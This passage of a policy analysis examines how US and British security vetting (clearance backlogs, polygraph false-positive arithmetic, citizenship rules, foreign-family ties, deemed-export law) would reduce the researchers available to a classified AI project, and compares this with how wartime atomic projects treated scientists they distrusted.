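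The Top Secret wait was longer in 2019, when the backlog was near its worst. ExecutiveGov gives averages for that year of 305 days for Top Secret and 163 for Secret, which fell to 135 and 89 by the third quarter of 2020. Secret clearances are not necessarily slower now than in 2019, because DCSA's older figures generally covered only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, while the latest ones cover all of them.

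The recovery after 2019 may also have been weaker than it looked. GAO found that DCSA began calculating its average times wrongly in fiscal 2020. The agency was supposed to exclude the slowest tenth of cases once and average the rest, but it also excluded the slowest tenth within each phase, which made the reported times too short. The mistake affected 95 per cent of clearances completed across the government, and DCSA corrected it only for data from fiscal 2025 onward. Official times also left out up to 15 days that applicants spent filling in or correcting the questionnaire.

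GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 63 per cent were inaccurate or incomplete. GAO did not select a representative sample of agencies or statistics, but the seven agencies report on more than 90 per cent of people with clearances.

Investigations have become much quicker. By early 2026 the fastest 90 per cent of Top Secret investigations took 57 days on average, down from 163 three quarters earlier, and the Performance Accountability Council called this the best performance in over a decade. In June 2026 DiMolfetta reported DCSA's claim that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours". The claim can apply only to parts of the process, since contractors were still waiting about eight months for a Top Secret clearance. For contractors, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation, so even an instant investigation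 would leave a wait of nearly five months.

Thirty-seven agencies also automate some adjudication, using a service that applies fixed rules to cases with no issues or only low-risk ones. The council reported that the service gets some people into public-trust jobs more than 20 days sooner. People with simple histories benefit most. A researcher who has lived in three countries and co-written papers with people in a fourth will probably still need a human adjudicator, although their case may move faster if simpler cases are automated.

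DCSA's stock of pending investigations has been growing again, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The council attributed the rise to a surge in requests and to continuous vetting, whose alerts create new cases.

Access to compartments takes longer still. In November 2025, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which examines how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a crisis. It found that a Top Secret clearance with SCI access generally takes at least six months and often a year or more. This estimate fits the official figures, because SCI access needs a further review and approval. At a public meeting in March 2026, a contractors' representative complained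 that problems with SCI nominations had gone unresolved for more than a year (NISPPAC 2026).

People who already hold a clearance can also face delays. Experts told LawAI that someone moving between agencies may wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept their clearance. Cleared staff would therefore not always be immediately available to a project that draws on several agencies and companies.

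The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers undergoing vetting can start on a preliminary determination, before the investigation ends. But only about half of agencies supplied data, the figure covers ordinary jobs such as those at the Department of Agriculture, and people who start early may not yet have access to classified information. LawAI's experts said that interim clearances can save several months, but that some agencies attach so many restrictions that the person can do little useful work. Such restrictions would be a serious problem in a project where almost everything was classified.

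Clearance delays take up a larger share of a shorter project. If a researcher can do nothing useful for eight months while waiting for clearance, a five-year project loses about 13 per cent of that person's time and a two-year project loses a third. A government that foresaw the need could avoid much of this loss by sponsoring people early. People who take another job while they wait are lost for the whole project.

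### The polygraph

Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test to the ordinary clearance process. The machine records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses the record to judge whether the person is lying. A secret AI project that adopted these agencies' standards might require the test for its most sensitive posts.

The polygraph can delay clearance even for people who pass it. In its *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, ODNI reported that rising demand for certified examiners and competition to hire them had raised costs and delayed decisions. In a law reproduced by PolicyRisk, Congress now requires agencies to report how many cases lasting over a year were delayed by a polygraph.

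Published polygraph failure rates are scarce, and the ODNI tables do not separate polygraph failures from other denials. The best-known figure comes from US Customs and Border Protection, which is not an intelligence agency. The Associated Press reported in 2017 that about two in three applicants there failed the polygraph, more than double the average at eight other law enforcement agencies. Applicants for border posts are a very different group from AI researchers, and some failed because they admitted to crimes, so the rate does not predict how many applicants to an AI laboratory would fail. But the gap between agencies suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how an agency runs the test and where it sets the threshold for failure.

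The National Research Council explained the problem with that threshold in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study the Department of Energy requested amid a dispute over testing scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, using a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.90, a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent person nine times out of ten. The studies the council reviewed typically found slightly lower accuracy, and most of them concerned specific incidents rather than general screening.

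| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to spare innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the suspicious setting, 1,606 people fail and eight of them are spies, so someone who fails has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy. With the lenient setting, 41 people fail and two are spies, which raises the chance to about 5 per cent. But eight of the ten spies then pass and keep their jobs, and their managers may trust them more because they passed.

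The cause is the rarity of spies rather than any peculiarity of the polygraph. If b is the proportion of spies, d the share of spies who fail and f the share of innocent people who fail, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is:

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

At the suspicious setting, the share of spies among those tested (b) is 0.001, the share of spies who fail (d) is 0.8, and the share of innocent people who fail (f) is 0.16. Even if the test caught every spy (d = 1), the chance that someone who failed was a spy would be about 0.6 per cent, because the innocent people who failed would still far outnumber the spies. Any check with a similar error rate would have the same problem, including one that used AI to search for suspicious patterns in people's finances or travel.

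In a project with 1,000 staff and one spy, a polygraph at the suspicious setting would have an 80 per cent chance of catching the spy and would also flag about 160 innocent people. If managers removed everyone who failed, the project would lose 16 per cent of its staff to the polygraph alone, about twice the CIA's denial rate for all causes in 2015. That is close to the worst case, because agencies need more than a polygraph result to act against someone. But investigators usually cannot prove that a person is not a spy, and agencies must resolve doubt against the applicant, so some innocent people who failed would never get back in.

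Defenders of the polygraph argue that people confess things before or during the examination, and that a spy may avoid an agency that uses it. This is a better argument than the test's accuracy. The National Research Council accepted that screening could have these effects, but concluded that the test was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees. It also warned that agencies could lose highly skilled people, both those who wrongly failed the test and those who stayed away to avoid it. Scientists who can easily find work elsewhere seem especially likely to stay away.

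The case depends partly on how common spies are. If one in every hundred staff on a project were a spy, rather than one in every thousand, the chance that someone who failed the strict test was guilty would rise from 0.5 to nearly 5 per cent. Harris and Harris think foreign agents have thoroughly penetrated the leading AI companies. Even if they are right, about 19 in 20 of the people who failed would be innocent.

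### Drug use and other deterrents

Past drug use is the deterrent people most often mention in connection with Silicon Valley. LawAI concluded that federal standards may disqualify AI experts or discourage them from coming forward, especially in places where drug use is more common. Its experts said that some agencies tolerated almost no past use while others disregarded use from several years earlier, and that waivers for badly needed people seemed to follow no consistent standard. These accounts are good evidence of how agencies behave but weaker evidence about researchers, since a few experts' impressions cannot establish how many people stay away.

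The recorded cases suggest that former drug users who admit their past use have less to fear than they might think. ClearanceJobs found that most drug cases in the 2025 appeals were decided by a failure to disclose past use or a stated intention to continue because state law allowed it. Someone who stopped two years ago and admits it is in a much better position than someone who lies. Better information could encourage former users to apply, but people who intend to keep using cannot get a clearance unless the law changes.

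Applicants' fear of being refused a clearance over their mental health can far exceed the actual risk. From 2012 to 2018, according to official figures quoted by Jones, Defense Department adjudicators took about 2.36 million actions and denied or revoked only 12 clearances on psychological grounds alone. Another 380 people were denied a clearance or had one revoked over a psychological concern combined with other issues. An applicant who avoids treatment, or doesn't apply, because of past depression is therefore guarding against a very unlikely outcome.

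RAND's 2026 work on applicants supports the same reading, since it found that confusion can discourage qualified people. But even a well-informed applicant may be unable to predict the result. Walsh and colleagues explain that each agency judges risk in light of its own mission, so one may accept an issue that another would not.

### Delays in Britain

Long waits occur in Britain as well as the United States. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found in *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) that the government's main vetting agency had repeatedly missed its targets for developed vetting, the check for people who need frequent access to top secret material. Demand had risen while the agency ran short of staff, and the delays had held up important government work, including some on national security.

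The similarity makes it less likely that one badly run agency causes the American delays. Intensive vetting needs trained people to conduct interviews and make judgements, and governments find it hard to add them quickly when demand jumps. A secret AI project that suddenly needed thousands of clearances would create such a jump. A government that considered the project urgent could process its applicants first, but everyone else would then wait longer.

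### Vetting, pay and slow hiring

Vacancies in government laboratories can have causes other than vetting. In September 2026 the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Vetting was delaying their start, but the agency needed so many hires because it was trying to rebuild after cutting its workforce the year before.

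LawAI identified several other obstacles for AI experts:

- Federal pay ceilings are far below what AI companies offer.
- Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months.
- Many experts own shares or options in AI companies, and conflict-of-interest law may require them to sell or stay out of related work.
- Hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recognise a good candidate.

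All of these would persist even if the government abolished clearances. Some would also run at the same time as the vetting, so adding the delays together would overstate the wait. If hiring takes five months and a clearance takes eight, and both start in the same week, the candidate waits eight months rather than thirteen.

The main obstacle would depend on how the project was organised. If the government hired researchers as civil servants, many would probably refuse because of the pay, and some of those refusals would be blamed on vetting. If it contracted an existing AI company and kept staff on their existing salaries and share plans, pay and recruitment would matter much less, and vetting would account for most of the remaining losses because the staff would already be doing the job. Writers on a national AI project usually imagine something closer to this second arrangement, so evidence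 from the civil service probably overstates the effect of pay on such a project and is of little use for estimating the effect of vetting.

### Data that would settle the size of the loss

The government already has some of the missing numbers. Congress requires ODNI to report how many initial cases end favourably and unfavourably, according to the law as published by FindLaw, but Jones says ODNI has not published an edition of the report since April 2020. Publishing it would give a proper denial rate for new applicants if agencies first corrected the records that GAO found faulty, but it would not show who withdrew or why.

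To learn how many recruits they lose to vetting, agencies would have to follow everyone who receives a conditional offer for a cleared post and record whether they started the questionnaire, when they left and where they went. Comparing these results with those for similar posts that offer the same pay but need no clearance would separate the effect of vetting from that of slow hiring. The Performance Accountability Council reported that DCSA plans to begin surveying applicants in December 2027. The survey will be part of the background investigation, so it will miss people whom vetting deters from applying.

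Counting the people who would not apply requires a survey of AI researchers. The most useful survey would present a hypothetical job to a random sample of US citizens at frontier companies, with the conditions varied at random. Some would see an ordinary secure job, and others the same job with a Top Secret investigation, an eight-month wait or a polygraph. Comparing acceptance rates between the groups would give an estimate of s, the share willing to apply, for each requirement. People do not always do what they say in surveys, so the most convincing evidence would come from a company that began requiring clearances for existing staff and published how many refused, failed or left.

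## Citizenship and foreign ties in AI research

AI research relies heavily on people from abroad, so a secret project would probably lose more talent to the citizenship rule than to any other part of vetting. How much more is uncertain, because clearance depends on current citizenship and the published counts mostly record where researchers were born or went to university.

### The citizenship rule and its one exception

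Agencies admit foreign experts to classified work through a Limited Access Authorization, which is not a clearance. The authorization allows access no higher than the Secret level and ends when the project does, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* adds that the person must have an unusual skill or urgently needed expertise, and that the government must generally show that nobody who already holds a clearance is available.

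A leading AI researcher would fit those conditions fairly well, but being limited to Secret information would probably keep them from the most important work. Officials would have good reason to classify a frontier model's weights as Top Secret or put them in a compartment. A project could classify some of its research only as Secret so that foreign experts could do it, but it would then be choosing classification levels partly to suit its staff, when officials are supposed to choose them by the damage a leak would cause.

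LawAI concluded that even the response to an AI crisis would often require security clearances, which would exclude the significant portion of AI experts in America who are not citizens.

### Citizens with relatives abroad

Naturalised citizens and people with two nationalities can hold clearances. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, explain that dual citizenship does not disqualify anyone and that the government keeps no blacklist of countries. Applicants need not give up a foreign passport, though some departments required this before 2017, and individual agencies may still set stricter standards than the common guidelines. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Pick a Side* argues for barring all dual citizens from classified information.

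A 2025 RAND study of how the government vets dual and naturalised citizens, summarised in later work by Walsh and colleagues, found that some applicants had received conflicting or wrong advice about whether they were eligible and what would happen to their foreign passports. Vague questions about foreign connections led people to give too much detail, too little, or the wrong kind, which slowed their cases. Clearer forms would help with these problems, but not when the foreign tie itself is the concern, as for an applicant whose mother lives in Beijing.

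For those applicants, the published decisions of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which omit applicants' names, are more informative than the guidelines. *ISCR Case No. 25-00962* (2026) concerned a 58-year-old electrical engineer at a defence contractor. He was born in Uzbekistan, took his first degree in Russia, lived in Israel for 16 years and served in its army reserve. He moved to the United States in 2008 and became a citizen in 2020.

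The judge saw little risk in the engineer's ties to Israel, even though his parents and sister live there and he speaks to them every week. The judge reasoned that Israeli officials would not endanger their relationship with Washington by coercing him. His service in the Israeli army did not count against him either, because he served before he became an American citizen.

He lost because of his wife's parents, a retired couple in Russia. They live mainly on a Russian state pension that Moscow could threaten to stop, and his wife speaks to her father about once a week. The concern was that Russia could put pressure on him through his family. The engineer had not visited Russia since 2007. Nobody alleged that he would choose to help Russia, and the judge wrote that the decision was no judgment on his character or loyalty.

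Under the same case, an applicant with relatives in a country that officials regard as hostile carries a "very heavy burden" of persuasion. Judges presume that a person cares about a spouse's immediate family, and they count contact every two or three months as frequent. It does not help the applicant if the relatives are obscure and unlikely to have been noticed by an intelligence service.

Applicants cannot easily resolve concerns about foreign ties by changing their behaviour. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), an applicant's wife had spoken to her parents less often to improve his chances of a clearance. The office's Appeal Board held that this motive undermined any credit for the reduced contact, since the relationship itself had not changed.

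Although there is no blacklist, the country where an applicant's relatives live can decide a case, and long residence in the United States may not outweigh it. The applicant in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 16-03625* (2018) had arrived from China in 1985 and had been an American citizen for about twenty years. He was in frequent contact with his father and two sisters in China and visited them almost every year, and the judge denied him a clearance. In the same office's *ISCR Case No. 15-01822* (2016), a woman with a mother and sister in China was also denied a clearance.

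These cases show that an otherwise blameless citizen can fail vetting on family ties alone. Such cases can also be slow; the engineer with Russian in-laws applied in May 2024 and got his answer in June 2026. They don't give a failure rate, because they include only people whose applications had already run into trouble and leave out, for example, an engineer with parents in Shanghai who got through at the first attempt.

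### Residence in Britain

For most applicants, Britain's vetting rules put more weight on length of residence than on citizenship, because investigators need records they can check. The usual minimum is three years' residence for a counter-terrorist check, five for security check clearance and ten for developed vetting. The intelligence agencies, however, recruit only British citizens.

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, has asked for a basic personnel check in its job advertisements and expressed a strong preference for people who could pass the counter-terrorist check. It has asked for higher clearance only for some posts, and has told applicants that it may be able to hire people of any nationality. A Canadian who had worked in London for four years could reasonably apply, whereas American rules would bar the same person from any post that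 needed a clearance.

A residence rule also excludes people. A British researcher who had spent the past six years at a company in San Francisco might find it harder to meet than the Canadian would. Most of the institute's work is also less secret than a classified frontier project would be. Its hiring rules therefore show that a government can employ foreign AI experts on sensitive work, but they don't show that Britain would give them access to its most closely held secrets.

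### Deemed exports

American companies can employ foreign researchers on their own secret work, but export law limits what the companies may show them. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, a company that lets a French engineer in San Francisco read controlled source code has legally exported that code to France.

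The company may therefore need a licence. According to Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security, each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be passed on. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Under separate, stricter rules for military technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

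Clearance law and export law divide a company's staff at different points:

| Researcher's status | Can hold a US clearance? | Counts as a foreign person in export law? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen by birth | Yes, after vetting | No |
| Naturalised or dual US citizen | Yes, but foreign ties may weigh heavily | No |
| Permanent resident (green card) | No | No |
| Temporary visa holder | No | Yes, unless a protected refugee or asylee |

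If a government turned a private laboratory into a classified project, permanent residents would lose the most. They can now work on export-controlled technology without a licence, but they would become ineligible for the work as soon as it was classified.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied these rules to entire AI models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to selected partners. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that a well-known figure published a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 (a way around its safeguards) on 10 June.

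The government's letter, which Anthropic received on 12 June, required a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to release it to any foreign person, including one in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, but said the technique had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

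Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening but kept its older models available. In ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the Associated Press called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for checking such models before release.

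The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, who lost access to the company's two most capable models. Press reports described this group differently. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, wrote of "foreign-born employees", which would include naturalised Americans, whom the order did not cover. Fortune (2026) wrote of non-citizen employees, which is closer but would include green-card holders. Anthropic's statement said "foreign national". The number of affected staff could differ by a large factor depending on the definition, and none of these accounts gives a figure.

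The restrictions lasted 18 days. In late June the government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 on a limited basis (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer. His letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), expressly included deemed exports, so foreign staff could use the models again. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

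The episode is weak evidence of what a project loses when it excludes foreigners. It was short, the staff kept their jobs and could use other models, and nobody has published an estimate of how much research it delayed. It also began with a worry about the public product, and the order covered foreign employees because the rule on deemed exports treats them much like customers overseas.

The episode shows that a government can impose a nationality rule on an AI company with a single letter and no notice. The decision of 30 June concerned only those two models, and Khawam and Schnabel warn that officials could do the same to any future model at any company. They also cite a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. A foreign researcher choosing between an American and a Canadian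 employer might reasonably consider the risk of such a rule.

### How many AI researchers are not citizens

The most frequently quoted figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Khawam and Schnabel report its finding that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This group includes people who moved to the United States as children and became citizens, and it can include someone born in Ohio who took a degree at Oxford, so the figure is not the share of researchers who could not get a clearance.

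If F is the share of researchers who are foreign-born or foreign-educated, and k is the proportion of those people who hold US citizenship, the share without citizenship is:

F × (1 − k)

If F is 70 per cent, the non-citizen share is about 47 per cent if a third of the group are citizens, and about 23 per cent if two-thirds are. CSET's figure is consistent with either, so it sets an upper limit on the non-citizen share but leaves the actual share uncertain by a factor of two or more.

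Studies of researchers from China have a similar weakness. MacroPolo, a think tank, classified researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by the country of their first degree. This is a sensible way to trace where talent comes from, but it counts a Chinese citizen who went to college in California as American, and it doesn't record naturalisation.

The numbers also change as people repeat them. Khawam and Schnabel cite MacroPolo as finding that 38 per cent of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. In its edition for the 2022 conference, MacroPolo also reported a figure of 38 per cent, but for top-tier researchers at American institutions. It put the share among top-tier researchers worldwide at 47 per cent, up from 29 per cent in 2019. Khawam and Schnabel may have combined figures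 for two different groups.

Khawam and Schnabel also say that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 edition, in which 28 per cent of all top-tier researchers worked in China. If nearly all of those had Chinese first degrees, fewer than half of the China-educated researchers worked outside China, whether in the US or elsewhere.

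For a secret project, the most relevant of these numbers is the share among researchers at American institutions. If it is near 38 per cent, the citizenship requirement and the vetting of foreign ties largely affect the same community. Members who have kept Chinese citizenship are ineligible, and many who have become Americans will have parents or siblings in China and face the very heavy burden that the appeal decisions describe.

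The best clue to researchers' legal status at a single company is still Katrina Mulligan's remark about the share of OpenAI's research team who were not US persons. "US person" is at least a legal category, but OpenAI may not be typical.

### Deterrence after earlier spying cases

Some people whom the rules would admit might still stay away, especially if they thought investigators would suspect them because of their ancestry. The United States has had two relevant experiences since the Cold War. (An earlier one, the loss of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen to China, belongs to the loyalty programmes of the 1950s.)

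Wen Ho Lee, an American citizen born in Taiwan, worked at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory until the Department of Energy had him dismissed in 1999, amid suspicion that he had given secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. He spent nine months in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

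In *Amid Race Profiling Claims, Asian-Americans Avoid Labs* (The New York Times, 2000), James Glanz reported that scientists of Asian descent were staying away from the weapons laboratories, particularly Los Alamos. This is the closest historical parallel to a secret AI project, since it concerns applications to an institution that does classified work. Some of those who did not apply were protesting, because Asian American academic groups had called for a boycott. Others may have been put off by the polygraphs and restrictions on foreign visitors that came in at about the same time. The case is good evidence that a single badly handled prosecution can hurt recruitment across an ethnic group, but much weaker evidence of how many people ordinary vetting deters.

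The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat Chinese economic espionage, and brought cases against academics accused of hiding ties to Chinese institutions. It ended the programme in February 2022, after complaints that prosecutors were treating people of Chinese origin as suspects.

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had obtained federal grants, 45 per cent said they wanted to avoid applying for more, and such scientists seem unlikely to apply for a security clearance.

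Those answers may overstate the loss, because people who felt threatened had more reason to fill in the survey, and people who think about leaving may not leave. But Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions (2024), in *Reverse Brain Drain?*, found that 75 per cent more China-born scientists left the United States after the initiative began, and that about two-thirds of them went to China. The pandemic and better job offers from Chinese universities probably caused part of this increase. Xie and colleagues also found that return migration had been growing steadily for some time.

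In the Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 top-tier AI researchers who had taken their first degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. The initiative ran for much of that time, so it cannot have caused a mass exodus from this group.

The two findings are compatible. A researcher can feel unsafe and refuse to deal with the federal government, yet keep working for a company in California that pays very well. That refusal is a fairly small loss for the country, but it might be a large one for a classified project, which would ask the same researcher to list relatives in China and submit to continuous monitoring.

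### An example with 1,000 researchers

Suppose that a government turns a laboratory of 1,000 AI researchers into a classified project and applies the present rules. Let n be the share without US citizenship, f the share of the citizens who have close family in a country that officials regard as hostile, and x the proportion of those citizens who fail vetting or refuse to undergo it. The number who remain is:

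1,000 × (1 − n) × (1 − f × x)

All the percentages in this table are assumptions. The range for n follows from the evidence above, but f and x are guesses.

| | Low assumptions | High assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers without US citizenship (n) | 25% | 50% |
| Citizens with close family in a hostile country (f) | 10% | 30% |
| Proportion of those citizens lost (x) | 40% | 80% |
| Lost to the citizenship rule | 250 | 500 |
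| Lost to foreign ties | 30 | 120 |
| Researchers remaining | 720 | 380 |

The project loses 28 per cent of its researchers in one case and 62 per cent in the other, not counting those who fail vetting over debts or drugs, or give up waiting. Both losses are several times larger than the denial rates intelligence agencies have reported for applicants.

In both cases, the citizenship rule accounts for at least four-fifths of the people excluded. If adjudicators cleared every citizen with family abroad, the project would recover only 30 people under the low assumptions and 120 under the high ones. Admitting permanent residents would probably help more. If half of the non-citizens had green cards, another 125 people would be eligible for vetting under the low assumptions and 250 under the high ones, though many of them would then face questions about their own relatives abroad.

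Better security could make up for these losses. If research speed fell in proportion to staff, strict vetting under the low assumptions would have to multiply the chance of keeping the secrets by about 1.4 to break even, for example by raising it from 50 per cent to just over 69 per cent. A supporter of tight security could believe vetting would achieve this. Under the high assumptions, it would have to multiply the chance by about 2.6, so if the secrets already had a 38 per cent chance of staying safe, even perfect security would only break even.

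Speed would probably fall by less than that if the people who left were ordinary members of large teams, because their colleagues could take over the most important tasks. It could fall by more if those who left were the only ones who knew how to do something.

### When a project needs particular people

Headcount is a poor measure of loss when work depends on rare skills. Suppose only three people in the country understand a problem well, such as why very large training runs become unstable, and each has a 40 per cent chance of qualifying for clearance. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³) that at least one is available and about a 6 per cent chance (0.4³) that all three are.

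The relevant number depends on the work. A project that needs only one of the three people, to explain a known technique, has a fairly good chance of getting one, but a project that needs all three because each knows a different part of the system will almost certainly have to work without at least one of them.

A frontier model requires more than one such speciality. Suppose there are five, each with three experts, and the project needs at least one expert in each. If each expert has a 40 per cent chance of being clearable, roughly what the high assumptions imply, the chance of covering all five is 0.784⁵, or about 30 per cent. With a 70 per cent chance for each expert, it would be about 87 per cent. So a project that could clear 40 per cent of its researchers would have many capable staff but would probably still lack an expert in at least one essential area.

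It is optimistic to assume that each expert's eligibility is independent of the others'. Specialists in a narrow field have often studied under the same professor or come from the same university, and if that university is in Beijing, they may all be ineligible for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the three experts always pass or fail together, the chance of getting at least one falls from 78 to 40 per cent, and the chance of getting all three rises to 40 per cent.

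A project could reduce the problem by paying excluded specialists to train cleared colleagues in techniques that are not secret, or by asking the specialists questions with the sensitive details removed. This would work best for knowledge that people can write down. It would work less well when a project needs an experienced researcher's judgement about why an experiment is failing, because the researcher would have to see the experiment.

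### The staffing records that would settle it

AI companies already hold much of the missing information. American employers must record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. A company could therefore publish the share of its researchers in each category without naming anyone. Separate figures for senior technical staff would be more useful, because non-citizens could make up 30 per cent of the whole company but 60 per cent of the people who lead its training runs.

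To estimate f, companies would need to know how many of their citizen researchers have close family in China, Russia or another country that adjudicators treat as hostile. Employers do not normally ask, and many staff would object if they did. An anonymous survey by an outside body would work better.

Only the government can supply the value of x. DCSA could publish how many naturalised citizens from each country of birth apply for clearances, what proportion it clears and how long it takes. Figures for engineers and scientists with parents in China would be particularly useful, since this group most closely matches the AI researchers in question.

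## How wartime atomic projects treated scientists they distrusted

The losses in that example occur if a government applies the rules as written, but a government in a hurry might not. The atomic projects of the 1940s are the closest precedent. Four states had to decide what to do with physicists they distrusted for their ancestry, nationality or politics. Germany drove many of them out years before it had an atomic project. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union employed people their rules or habits would have excluded, often because someone powerful wanted them.

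### Germany: the dismissals of 1933

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law removing Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. The law exempted people who had held their posts since 1914, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the First World War. It had no exemption for scientific importance. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics who had fought at the front, could have stayed but resigned in protest. The government withdrew the exemptions in 1935.

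Max Planck, who led Germany's main research organisation, wrote in an account published in 1947 that he had pleaded with Hitler for Jewish scientists in May 1933 and that Hitler had flown into a rage. Historians doubt some details of the account, but the regime made no general exception for useful scientists after the meeting.

It is hard to measure what a department loses when scientists leave, because good departments attract both good people and money. The economist Fabian Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the dismissals as a natural experiment. The government dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, regardless of their departments' quality, and some departments lost many scientists while others lost none. Waldinger compared how much research the departments produced afterwards, then made the same comparison between departments whose buildings were destroyed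 by Allied bombing and those whose buildings were spared.

Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the loss of capital would move it to about the 48th. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980, when Waldinger's data end.

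Losing the most eminent scientists did particular damage. In an earlier paper, from 2012, Waldinger found no sign that the scientists who stayed published less because they had lost colleagues in their department. The lasting harm therefore probably came from losing the dismissed scientists' own work and from replacing them with weaker scientists.

These estimates concern published university research. Physics in the 1930s needed little equipment by modern standards, whereas frontier AI needs enormous computing power, so people may not matter four times as much as equipment in an AI project. The slow recovery is more worrying, because German universities had decades to fill the vacancies, far longer than any project racing a rival would have.

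The Nazi state made exceptions for some people it distrusted. In 1937 an SS newspaper attacked the physicist Werner Heisenberg as a "white Jew" for defending modern theoretical physics, and the SS investigated him for about a year. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, then cleared him and wrote to a subordinate that Germany must not lose him. Heisenberg later led part of the German uranium research. Exceptions for people of Jewish ancestry were much rarer.

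### Whether the dismissals cost Germany the bomb

The damage to German physics does not prove the claim, often made in popular histories, that Hitler lost the atomic bomb by expelling the people who could have built it. *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) describes how Germany had been a driving force in nuclear physics, and how many young scientists who fled it joined an international network that pressed Britain and the United States to act. But enough talent stayed for Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann to discover nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, more than five years after the dismissals began. In June 1939 Hahn's assistant published a paper on the explosive potential of nuclear energy.

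Germany never built the industry needed for a bomb. The American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. In early 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up on a large programme. An army report that February had estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive, so the army did not give up simply because it failed to see that a bomb was possible. More physicists might have produced better results earlier and made a stronger case for spending the money, but they could not have supplied the factories. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the dismissals gave Germany's enemies some of the people who started and staffed their projects.

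### Britain: enemy aliens and the first bomb calculation

Rudolf Peierls, born in Germany, and Otto Frisch, born in Austria, were Jewish physicists in Birmingham who had settled in Britain after Hitler came to power. When war began, they became enemy aliens, the legal term for citizens of a hostile country. The authorities kept them out of secret work on radar, which left them time to think about uranium.

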